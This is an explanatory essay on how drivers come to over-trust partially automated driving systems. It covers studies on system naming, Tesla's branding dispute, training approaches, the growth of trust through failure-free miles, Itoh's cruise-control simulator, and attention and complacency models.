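Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the DriveAssist group that the system would cope in all eight potential collisions and in seven of the 18 driving conditions. But in five of the other 11 conditions, including heavy rain and heavy snow, slightly more of the DriveAssist group expected it to cope.

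After the drive, the groups' confidence differed significantly for only three of the eight collisions, mostly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. Its confidence rose significantly for five of them, while the AutonoDrive group's did not change significantly for any. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down on tight curves more than doubled. Both groups also became more confident about roadworks with shifted lanes, which the system was not designed to handle.

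The AutonoDrive group also became more confident that the system could handle heavy rain and snow, although every drive took place in dry daylight. Participants had seen the system work well and seem to have expected it to do so in conditions they had not experienced. Other errors persisted. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system does not respond to vehicles on either side, but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group did, and neither figure had changed significantly from beforehand.

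Before driving, 45% of the AutonoDrive group also said they would be more willing to hold a handheld phone conversation with the system on than without it, against 13% of the DriveAssist group. Some of this gap may arise because the DriveAssist text told drivers not to use a handheld device, while the matching AutonoDrive passage did not. Willingness to eat at the wheel differed just as widely (65% against 27%), and after driving it had risen to 73% and 40%.

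On the road, AutonoDrive drivers had their hands away from the wheel 88% of the time and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for DriveAssist drivers. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this behaviour shows confidence in the system and not necessarily misuse.

The end of the mapped road provided a better test of safety. There the system handed back control with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance warning, and about a fifth of the drivers took more than four seconds to take the wheel. The difference between the two names was not statistically significant. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) nevertheless lists slower responses by AutonoDrive drivers among its key findings, because 23% of them took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. The timings are weak evidence either way, because the researcher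 in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for that.

How people learned about the system made little difference to their beliefs but some difference to how they drove. Those who had ridden along for a demonstration kept their feet off the pedals most (79% of the time, against 49% for those who had watched the video) and were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. They also rated their training more useful for learning how to switch the system on than the video group did. They had already watched the system succeed for a few miles of motorway before their own drive, which may explain why they were more at ease and slower to take the wheel.

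### When the description does not match the car

Singer and Jenness changed only the description of the car. In a study for NHTSA, Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute changed both the description and the car. They modified the steering of an Infiniti Q50 to work at one of two levels. At the high level, the car stayed in the centre of the lane and handled most curves. At the low level, it wandered from one lane marking to the other and could not take curves without help.

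Before driving, 96 participants aged 24 to 54 watched a video about the system. Some were told that they "may need to intervene in rare circumstances", and others that they "will likely need to intervene". The video described the car's system accurately for half the participants and inaccurately for the other half.

On a 36-mile public route, drivers who had watched the more favourable video were more likely to have their hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample, whether the car was at the high or the low level. Russell and colleagues describe this in their conclusions as "three times as likely", but 3.1 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If a quarter of one group took their hands off, an odds ratio of 3.1 would mean that about half of the other group did, whereas "three times as likely" would mean three-quarters. The confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 9.3, so the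 true effect could be close to nothing or very large.

The drivers then moved to a closed test track, where the researchers invited them to text or watch videos while the car steered at 40 mph. Across these runs, the description alone made no difference to what drivers did with their hands or eyes, and it mattered only in combination with the car. In the more capable car, drivers who had watched the favourable video looked away from the road 6.4 percentage points more of the time than those who had watched the cautious one, or about one extra second in every 15.

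Halfway through, the researchers staged an emergency. For some drivers, a team member in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to move the car over the lane line. For others, the vehicle ahead swerved away, revealing a much slower one. Thirteen people had done nothing after six seconds, when the experimenters stepped in. Neither the description nor the car's real ability had a detectable effect on how long drivers took to resolve the emergency.

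The description did not detectably change how much the drivers said they trusted the steering, either. This does not fit well with the simple explanation that an optimistic description raises trust and trust makes people let go of the wheel. The rating scale may have been too coarse to detect a real difference. People who had heard they would probably need to intervene may also have kept hold of the wheel because that sounded like an instruction, without trusting the car any less.

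*Introduction matters* (2018), by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, did find a difference in an emergency. Singer and Jenness, and also DeGuzman, summarise the experiment, which used a German driving simulator with a Level 3 system. Some participants read an introduction meant to raise their trust by making takeovers seem rarer and less critical, and others read one meant to lower it. The first group rated their trust higher, looked more at a side task and were less likely to step in when it was unclear whether the car was driving safely. When a stationary vehicle blocked the road, they took over later and crashed more often.

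Level 3 systems allow the driver to look away, so spending more time on the side task was not misuse, but the late takeovers and crashes were failures of the driver's role. The American experiments were less likely to find such an effect because a researcher sat in the car, ready to prevent a crash. Körber and colleagues compared two slanted introductions, which probably differed more than an ordinary sales brochure differs from a balanced one. The introductions also changed both what people knew about takeovers and how much they trusted the car. DeGuzman notes that it is unclear whether knowledge changes reliance directly or only by changing trust.

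### What drivers infer from a name

The AutonoDrive experiment cannot isolate the effect of a system's name, because the researchers changed the name, text, pictures and presenter's manner together. Surveys come closer to isolating it, and Singer and Jenness report three from 2017 to 2020. Abraham and colleagues found that a system's name can influence how people think responsibility is divided between driver and car. Nees found that people associate "Autopilot" with a higher level of automation than they do the brand names of other Level 2 systems. Teoh found that people were more likely to think it safe to do other things while using a system called Autopilot than while using one with another name.

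These surveys measure opinions, not driving. "Autopilot" was also the most famous name, so people may have been recalling news stories and videos as much as interpreting the word. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, NTSB member Christopher Hart had raised the concern that drivers might conclude from the name that they need not pay attention.

Singer and Jenness suggest that branding can influence even people who know it is misleading. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group, but the AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system more. The comparison is between whole groups, however, so the people who recognised that the name exaggerated may not be the same people who overestimated the system.

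### The dispute over Tesla's names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023 over its advertising. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that, from May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV alleged that this was misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

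Tesla then replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot", and the case went to a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge ruled against Tesla, finding that its naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's California licences to manufacture and sell vehicles. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

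Buyers in California sued Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. Tesla replied that nothing showed that all of them had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in October 2026 and broke up the group, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports. The ruling did not settle whether the statement was misleading. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

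Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but in October 2026 it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) links the change to Tesla's efforts to win approval there. The Dutch regulator had approved a more restricted version in April and stated that a car using it "is not self-driving".

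The California decision is a legal finding about advertising, and it does not establish how many Tesla drivers the names misled or whether those drivers watched the road less. The surveys of names were all done before Tesla added "(Supervised)", so they can't show whether the extra word helps.

### Teaching the system's limits or the driver's role

If wrong expectations cause over-reliance, correcting them should make drivers more careful. Most training tries to do this by teaching the limits of the system, usually from the owner's manual, and some evidence supports this approach. DeGuzman cites a survey in which drivers who did not know or were unsure of the limits of cruise control were more willing to use it where it does not work. In a simulator study, drivers who knew that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one.

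Training can also prepare drivers better than experience does. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey compared people who had owned a car with adaptive cruise control for six months, novices who had studied material from an owner's manual, and novices with no training. The trained novices knew the system's limits best and took over fastest in a simulator, followed by the owners and then the untrained novices.

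The main objection to relying on manuals is that they can list dozens of limits, and drivers forget the ones they never encounter. Casner and Hutchins, who compare drivers with airline pilots, report that airlines first tried to teach automation by adding text to the operating manuals, and that pilots could not be expected to remember it all. Limits also differ between makers, so the list for one car may be wrong for the next. Explaining how the system works does not seem to help either. Boelhouwer and colleagues taught people how the sensors work and how far they reach, but this did not improve their decisions about when to take over.

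Drivers who know and remember a system's limits may still not change their behaviour. In DeGuzman's survey of North American drivers, among those with experience of driver assistance, people who knew more about it did not differ significantly from those who knew less in how much they trusted it or how they intended to rely on it. On a test track, 30% of drivers hit an inflatable car despite classroom training on the system's limits.

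DeGuzman proposes teaching drivers their role instead of listing situations the system may not handle. The training tells them that the system is fallible, that they must always pay attention, and that they should not count on it to make an evasive manoeuvre. The message is short, which matters because such training is voluntary, and it stays true when the driver changes cars or the maker updates the software.

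DeGuzman first compared short online training videos about the driver's role with ones about the system's limits, and found few differences. In interviews, though, people who had never used these systems seemed to lose interest in them after hearing about the limits. DeGuzman then tested both kinds of training in a simulator, where the car also warned drivers who looked away for too long. The limits training did not help, but drivers who had learned about their role made fewer long glances at a side task and took over sooner when a conflict with another vehicle threatened.

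This is the best evidence that a few minutes of instruction can change what drivers do, but it comes from one simulator study, and drivers may behave differently months later in their own cars. In the AAA experiment, nearly everyone could state the driver's role correctly, including the people who then expected the car to avoid a vehicle cutting in from the side. Being able to state that role on a questionnaire straight after training may therefore be a poor guide to whether a person fulfils it on the road.

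The better kind of training depends partly on the error it is meant to prevent. A driver who is reading messages needs a reason to look up, and a reminder of the driver's role provides one without a list of hazards. The drivers who crashed in Itoh's simulator were already looking ahead, but they did not know how hard cruise control could brake.

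## How trust grows when nothing goes wrong

The drivers in Itoh's simulator had to judge cruise control from what they saw. Most owners do the same, and they mostly see the system succeed. Trust tends to rise during such uneventful driving. Whether it rises too far depends on what those successes lead drivers to expect in situations they have not yet met.

### Prediction, success, revision

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe how trust grows in a loop that starts before the first drive. Advertising, friends and manuals give the driver expectations. On the road, the driver expects the car to do something, such as slow down behind a lorry, and sees whether it does. The driver then revises beliefs about how reliable, predictable and competent the system is, and trust shifts with those beliefs. The revised beliefs shape what the driver expects next.

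A success that the driver fully expected changes their trust little, so trust should rise quickly at first and then level off. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues found this pattern on real roads (*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*). Fifteen people made ten drives with adaptive cruise control, and their trust levelled off at about the fifth drive.

Trust can also rise within a single drive. Kraus et al. had 15 people play Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove them 23 miles and overtook slower traffic seven times. The car prompted them to take over once but never malfunctioned. Their average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. It had already been 4.6 before they tried the car, so a large part of their trust did not come from using it.

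Relying on a system also gives a driver more chances to see it work. A driver who trusts cruise control brakes later and sees it complete more of each stop, while one who always brakes early learns little about what it would have done. In the survey part of the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, drivers felt more willing to give up control of the car as they gained experience with Level 2 automation.

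### A model of trust from one second to the next

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, describe changes in a driver's trust with one equation:

T(k+1) = a · T(k) + b · d(k) + c

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and k counts seconds. On a difficult road, which in the experiment meant a construction zone, d is 1; otherwise it is 0. The number a is how much of the current trust carries over to the next second, b is the effect of a difficult road, and c is a constant added every second on any road.

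For a driver with a = 0.99, b = −0.003 and c = 0.008, trust on an easy road levels off at c / (1 − a), which is 0.8. If the driver's trust starts at 0.5, it gets halfway to 0.8 in a little over a minute and reaches about 0.79 after five minutes. In a construction zone, trust moves toward (b + c) / (1 − a) instead, which is 0.5.

Perceived risk and mental workload follow equations of the same form. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below its own threshold, or workload is above its own. Suppose only trust matters for this driver and the threshold is 0.7. Starting from 0.8, trust falls below the threshold after about 40 seconds of roadworks, and the driver takes over. With a threshold of 0.4, the driver would never take over, however long the roadworks lasted. Drivers who report the same trust can therefore differ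 greatly in how much trouble it takes before they take over.

To estimate the numbers in the equation, Jeevanandam and Jain put 16 people aged 19 to 31 in a simulated Level 3 car on a city route and asked them about their trust, perceived risk and workload at intersections. The car never made a mistake, but the participants did not know in advance that it wouldn't. On average, roadworks lowered trust. The constant c was also positive on average, so trust drifted upwards during uneventful driving. Because a was below 1, the equation makes this rise slow down and stop at a ceiling, although Jeevanandam and Jain describe it as a steady increase.

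The model fitted nine of the 16 people well on all three ratings. For 13 of the 16, it matched whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. But for three of those 13, it never predicted a change and scored well because they seldom or never switched the automation on or off. The model did less well at predicting later behaviour. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to the first half of the drive for seven people and tested it on the second half, it was right more than 80% of the time for four of them but only about 40% of the time for two others.

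The equation has no term for how well the system performs. Because the car performed perfectly, the data could not show the effect of a failure. The model also assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn by watching it. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax that assumption. For now, the model describes how trust can rise towards an upper limit that can be the same for a good system and a poor one.

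### The arithmetic of failure-free miles

Suppose a Level 2 system fails at random, on average once every 5,000 miles, and the driver must intervene each time. The probability of driving m miles without a failure is then e^(−m/5,000), which is 67% for 2,000 miles. If 1,000 drivers each covered 2,000 miles, they would have to intervene about 400 times in total, but about 670 of them would experience no failure, 268 would experience one, and 62 would experience two or more.

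A driver does not know the system's true failure rate and has to infer it from the miles driven without a failure. If the system fails at a rate of r per mile, the chance of n miles without a failure is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a failure, any rate up to about 3/n is still plausible, in the sense that it would produce such a record at least 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

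| Miles without a failure | Share of drivers with such a record, if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 miles | Worst rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 1 in 167 miles |
| 2,000 | 67% | 1 in 667 miles |
| 5,000 | 37% | 1 in 1,667 miles |
| 10,000 | 14% | 1 in 3,333 miles |
| 15,000 | 5% | 1 in 5,000 miles |

Suppose a partially automated driving system fails on average once in 5,000 miles. After 2,000 miles without a failure, the driver still cannot rule out a failure rate 7.5 times as high. To be reasonably sure that the system fails no more than once in 5,000 miles, the driver would need 15,000 miles without a failure, and only one driver in 20 would get that far.

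It is reasonable for a driver to trust the car more after 2,000 miles without a failure. Suppose the driver initially thinks it equally likely that the system fails on average once in 500 miles or once in 5,000. The first system would get through 2,000 miles without a failure only 2% of the time, and the second 67% of the time. The clean record therefore raises the odds in favour of the better system from even to about 37 to 1. But even the better system has a 33% chance of failing at least once in the next 2,000 miles, so the driver would be wrong to conclude that failures don't happen rather than that they are rare.

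Real failures are also not spread evenly over miles. If the system fails only in heavy rain, once in every 200 such miles, and 4% of driving is in heavy rain, it again averages one failure in 5,000 miles. A driver who has covered 2,000 dry miles has learned nothing about how the system performs in rain, and in the first heavy rain the risk per mile is 25 times the average. This is one reason Walker, Forster and colleagues would measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met.

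The roads on which people first use a system may therefore affect how quickly they relax. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week field trial in which one group took to distracting activities sooner than earlier work had suggested. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that this group drove a lot on roads where the system performs well.

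### Itoh's cruise control experiment

In Itoh's experiment, 12 people aged 26 to 55 each made 70 drives over four days. The simulated road was a nearly straight expressway, and every drive ended at the back of a traffic jam. Cruise control could slow the car at up to 0.25 G, did not respond to stationary objects, and cut out below 5 km/h, so drivers always had to finish the stop themselves. Itoh asked the drivers to drive safely and to use cruise control as much as possible. They knew its braking had a limit but not what the limit was, and nobody had told them how it responded to stationary vehicles.

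| What the vehicle ahead did | Drives per person | What cruise control could do | Crashes among all 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked gently to a stop, at 0.1 G | 42 | Slow the car in time | None |
| Braked to a stop at 0.2 G | 18 | Slow the car in time, close to its limit | None |
| Braked to a stop at 0.35 G | 7 | Brake, but not hard enough | 3 in 84 drives |
| Changed lanes at 50 km/h, exposing a stopped queue | 2 | Nothing | None in 24 drives |
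| Changed lanes at 100 km/h, exposing a stopped queue | 1 | Nothing | 1 in 12 drives |

In 60 of the 70 drives, cruise control did what the driver needed. Itoh measured reliance by the car's speed when the driver braked. A lower speed meant the driver had left more of the stop to the system.

Two of the 12 participants were unwilling to rely on cruise control and braked as soon as they noticed the car ahead slowing. The other ten let it handle more of the gentle stops. Three of these ten each crashed once when the car ahead braked at 0.35 G. A fourth, participant 11, crashed on the last drive, when the car ahead changed lanes and exposed the stopped queue. All four had their eyes on the road, so falling attention does not explain the crashes.

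Participant 11 is the clearest example. In almost all the stops from 100 km/h at 0.1 G, this driver let cruise control slow the car until it cut out. In the 0.35 G drives, the driver braked a little later each time but never had a crash or a near miss, and so got no warning that this was risky. In an interview afterwards, the driver said they had expected cruise control to slow the car at least somewhat as it approached the queue. Cruise control had slowed the car behind a stopping vehicle dozens of times, and Itoh thinks these successes led the driver to expect the same behind a vehicle that had already stopped.

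The three who had already crashed braked early on that last drive. Itoh suggests that they might also have hit the queue if they had met it before their first crash, but the experiment cannot test this because everyone did the drives in the same order.

### The ripple effect

Itoh calls the spread of trust from easy situations to harder ones a ripple effect. A driver who sees cruise control cope with braking at 0.1 G reasonably expects it to do so again, but also becomes a little more confident that it can handle 0.2 G. After it has handled 0.2 G several times, the driver starts to think it can handle 0.35 G too, although it can't.

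People commonly judge one another this way. In Itoh's example, a supervisor gives a subordinate an easy task, sees it done well, and then tries a harder one. This makes sense with a person, whose skill may grow with practice. Cruise control does not get better at hard braking by doing a lot of gentle braking. A software update might improve it, but a driver can't learn that from earlier successes.

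One of the 60 Australian drivers interviewed for *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) described something similar on the road. Cruise control had once brought this driver's car to a complete stop at traffic lights. At another red light, the driver wondered why the car wasn't stopping and had to brake quickly. Cruise control stopped the car only for a vehicle in front, and this time there was none. Another driver was so used to blind-spot warnings that, in a car without them, the lack of a signal seemed to mean that nothing was there. These are drivers' own accounts, so they illustrate the error but don't show how common it is.

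Itoh's own evidence for the ripple effect is suggestive but has several weaknesses:

- Itoh inferred reliance from when people braked and reports no ratings of trust during the drives. Braking may have become later through habit, or because people got used to the simulator, without any change in what they expected of the system.
- Drivers who braked late in a 0.2 G drive tended to brake late in the next 0.35 G drive as well (a correlation of 0.54). This is what a ripple effect would produce, but it would also appear if some people simply brake late in every situation.
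- Itoh formed the groups after seeing who crashed. Those who crashed had braked significantly later in the easier drives than the others, but late brakers are more likely to crash anyway. The test also treated hundreds of stops by the same few people as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.
- The simulated car gave no alert at maximum braking. Itoh left the alert out on purpose, so that people would not simply react to it, but some real systems do tell the driver that they have reached their limit.

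Itoh says that the ripple model has not been verified quantitatively and that it is unclear whether the over-trust seen in the simulator occurs on real roads. With 12 participants and four crashes, the experiment shows that attentive drivers can rely on cruise control beyond its braking limit, but not how many do.

### After the first failure

In Itoh's experiment, a crash or near miss made drivers more cautious. Itoh counted a near miss when 1/THW + 4/TTC was above 2 at the moment the driver braked. THW is the time the car would take to reach the present position of the vehicle ahead, and TTC is the time to a collision if neither vehicle changed speed. In ordinary traffic, people usually brake before the sum reaches 2, for example before THW falls to 1 second and TTC to 4 seconds. After a crash or near miss, drivers braked earlier in at least the next several 0.35 G drives and also in the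 0.2 G drive that followed, so it seems caution can spread to other situations.

The simulator studies by Kraus et al. also measured trust before and after a malfunction. Halfway through the 23-mile drive, the Level 3 car malfunctioned for a second group of 16 people. It sounded a signal, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder. Average trust in this group fell from 5.7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 at the next measurement, and reached 6.0 by the end of the series of overtakes. The group whose car had not malfunctioned ended at 5.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. After a few more miles without trouble, the malfunction therefore had no detectable effect on trust.

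The first takeover request also lowered trust briefly. After a second one at the end of the drive, trust fell and did not recover in either group. Kraus et al. leave open whether repeated requests do lasting harm to trust. The last measurement came soon after the second request, so trust had little time to recover.

Kraus et al. explain the dip partly by drivers' expectation that automation works almost perfectly, which other researchers call the "perfect automation schema". In this account, a failure lowers trust because it violates that expectation, so drivers who expect the failure should not lose trust. A second study with 47 people tested this. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop in a practice drive. When the malfunction came later,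 their trust barely changed (5.75 before, 5.67 after). Among the unprepared participants, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 and then recovered. The explanation did not lower initial trust.

Each group had only 11 to 13 people, and Kraus et al. tested each group separately for a dip in trust but did not test whether the dips differed between groups. The result is also only partly about over-trust, because the car failed safely and alerted the driver every time, so regaining trust in it was not obviously a mistake. A driver whose Level 2 system misses a stopped car without warning would have better reason to stay wary, but these studies did not include that kind of failure.

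### When trust falls or settles

Experience does not always raise trust. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) gave 106 employees of the Dutch road authority their first drive in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and tried two cars from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo. Before the drive, straight after it and two weeks later, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations.

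Trust rose in only two situations, following other traffic on the motorway (from 4.2 to 4.6) and braking when the vehicle in front brakes hard. All the cars could handle both. In five situations it fell:

| Situation | Before | After | Did drivers meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve on a motorway | 3.6 | 2.8 | Yes, most did |
| Deer crossing the motorway | 2.7 | 2.2 | No |
| Heavy rain | 3.0 | 2.6 | No |
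| Driving at night | 3.6 | 3.3 | No |

The fifth was a lane that ends, which none of the cars could deal with. Trust fell most for tight curves, where the cars occasionally strayed out of their lane. But it also fell for rain, deer and darkness, which nobody encountered on the drive. Drivers who saw the car fail at one thing may have come to doubt it in other situations, which would be a ripple effect in the other direction. Or they may have learned about these limits from the expert in the passenger seat, who explained how the car worked. The questionnaire also described the situations slightly differently before and after the drive, which may explain some of the change.

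Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive group, by contrast, became more confident about the system in rain and snow after a dry drive that gave it few chances to fail. The Dutch route included curves where the cars had visible trouble. Both results make sense if drivers judge how a system will perform in conditions they have not seen by how well it has just performed.

How trust changes also depends on what drivers expect. In an experiment published by Beggiato and Krems in 2013, 51 people read a realistic, an idealised or a wrong description of adaptive cruise control before using it. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, concludes that a description that leaves out the problems raises trust only for a while, and that trust then falls steadily when drivers run into limits they did not expect. Drivers' understanding of the system became more realistic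 with experience even when they started with a wrong or incomplete picture, but the more they had to correct, the less they trusted it. According to the thesis, trial and error without accompanying information is therefore a poor way to arrive at stable trust.

This favours the view that experience corrects trust, as long as drivers encounter the system's limits. As the last section noted, drivers forget limits they have read about but never encountered, so a period without problems can undo some of the benefit of a good manual.

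Drivers can come to understand a system better without trusting it more. Metz and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype Level 3 system on real roads. According to Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's summary, drivers understood the system better, accepted it more and felt safer in it with repeated use, but their trust did not rise overall. The pattern also differed between operational domains. Drivers may have trusted the system about as much as it deserved from the start, or their reasons to trust it more may have been offset by reasons to trust it less. The summary does not include enough information to tell which explanation is correct.

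*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) also separates trust from the driver's mental model of the system. Among 26 people, some of whom already used cruise control, the mental model affected how drivers reacted when the system failed, but trust did not. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of trust. Still, the result suggests that what a driver believes about a particular limit matters more in an emergency than general confidence in the system.

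In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 36 people drove through a simulated roundabout with a system that warned of imminent crashes. Trust rose over time among the half whose warnings were timed fairly accurately, and fell among the half whose warnings were often badly timed. Trust followed performance because these drivers could notice the system's errors. Drivers using a Level 2 system that makes an error once in thousands of miles have far less evidence to judge it by.

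### Showing drivers the limit

If drivers come to trust a system too much because its successes hide how close it came to its limit, showing them the remaining margin should prevent this. In Itoh's simulator, a gentle stop at 0.1 G used 40% of the available braking and a stop at 0.2 G used 80%, but drivers experienced both as successes. A meter showing these percentages would warn them after the second stop that the next one could exceed the limit. Itoh proposed a display of the braking limit that works this way.

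Seppelt and Lee (2007) built a display that makes the limits of cruise control visible by continuously showing the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision. In their simulator, drivers who had the display braked faster and more consistently when a situation called for more braking than cruise control could supply. This supports the idea that drivers rely on the system for too long partly because they cannot tell when it is nearing its limits. However, the display also made the danger easier to see, and that alone could have made drivers brake sooner, whatever they believed about cruise control.

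More recent displays often show what the car has detected. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that showing drivers the automated vehicle's view of its surroundings led them to switch the automation off less often, without making them slower to take over. Switching it off less often is an improvement only if drivers had been doing so unnecessarily. Drivers would also switch it off less often if the display persuaded them to leave it on in conditions it could not handle, and that would increase over-trust.

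Displays are less helpful to drivers who misunderstand what the system is for. Itoh's simulated car had an icon that lit up while cruise control was tracking a vehicle and went out when it lost the vehicle. On the final drive, the icon therefore went out once the car ahead had changed lanes, but participant 11 still waited for cruise control to slow down for the stopped vehicle ahead. The other 11 participants braked in time, though the experiment doesn't show that the icon helped them. An unlit icon shows that the system is no longer following a vehicle, but to understand the danger, the driver must also know that the system will not brake for the stopped one.

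## Why drivers watch the road less

The drivers who crashed in Itoh's simulator were watching the road, but many drivers watch it less once the car steers and controls its speed. Expecting too much of the car is only one possible reason. Attention can also fade after half an hour with little to do, even in drivers who are wary of the system. And steering by hand draws the eyes to the road, so drivers who aren't steering may look at it less, whatever they believe about the car.

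These causes can act on the same driver at the same moment, but they should appear at different times and respond to different remedies.

| Cause | When looking should fall off | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust makes looking seem unnecessary | Over days or weeks, as the system keeps succeeding | Evidence that the system can fail |
| Vigilance declines | Within a single drive, often in the first half hour | A rest, or something to do |
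| The link between eyes and hands is broken | As soon as the car takes over the steering, but not with cruise control alone | Steering by hand |

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator gets little practice at these tasks, and the more reliable the plant, the less practice there is.

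Bainbridge drew on laboratory research into vigilance. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

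A Level 2 driver is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator but has seconds instead of minutes to respond. A road is far more varied than a blank dial, though, so Mackworth's half-hour figure may not apply to driving.

### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people miss more failures when they rely on automation. Forty people worked on a simple computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

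For some people the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was catching only about a third of the routine's failures, while the second was catching about four-fifths. In a second experiment, people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability changed.

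The people who only watched gauges did well, which would be unexpected if vigilance decline were the whole explanation. This suggests that the people with three tasks had shifted their attention to the two that needed their hands. On this reading, people become complacent only when they have something else to do, and a steady machine is easier to neglect. A driver on an empty motorway with no phone within reach may therefore watch the road more closely than one with messages to answer.

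### How much looking is enough?

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their time in the best possible way. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often the person should look and then show that they look less often than that.

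A simple model, made up for illustration and not taken from any published study, shows what "ought to" could mean. Suppose a driver makes r evenly spaced looks at the road per second, and each costs c in effort or in time taken from something else. Hazards that the car cannot handle arise at random, λ of them per second on average. Each waits until the driver's next look, and each second of waiting costs k. The gap between looks is 1/r seconds, so a hazard waits half of that on average, and the total cost per second is:

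C(r) = c·r + λk/(2r)

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best rate:

r* = √(λk/2c)

The best rate of looking is proportional to the square root of the hazard rate, so a hazard that is 100 times rarer justifies looking a tenth as often. If one look every 2 seconds is best when a hazard comes up once an hour, one look every 20 seconds is best when it comes up once in 100 hours. A driver who looks away more as the car improves may be adjusting sensibly, which supports Moray and Inagaki's objection.

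But the model assumes that each second of delay costs the same, and on the road it often does not. Suppose the driver must see the hazard within 2 seconds or crash. Someone who looks every 20 seconds will see one such hazard in ten in time and hit the other nine. If a crash costs K, the cost for anyone who looks less often than every 2 seconds becomes:

C(r) = c·r + λK(1 − 2r)

This is a straight line in r, so the best choice is always at one end, either looking every 2 seconds or not looking at all. With a hazard once in 100 hours, looking every 2 seconds takes 180,000 glances for each hazard. That is worthwhile if a crash is worse than the bother of 180,000 glances, as a crash at motorway speed surely is. Making the hazard 100 times rarer does not justify looking a tenth as often here.

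Many hazards give longer notice. Drivers can see a queue on a straight road from far away, so an occasional look is enough to catch it. But a driver who has looked away cannot know whether the next hazard will be one of these.

The driver also does not know λ, the failure rate, and even after thousands of miles without a failure, a wide range of rates remains plausible. A driver who thought failures were ten times rarer than they are would look at the road about a third as often as they should, even under the first, more forgiving formula.

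### Trust and where drivers look

*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth et al., 2016) is the best-known evidence that trust makes drivers watch the road less. In a driving simulator, 35 people did a visually demanding task while the car drove in a highly automated mode. Those who reported more trust tended to check on the driving less often, and people whose trust rose during the session tended to check less as it went on. Checking less could also increase trust, because people who check less see fewer small errors.

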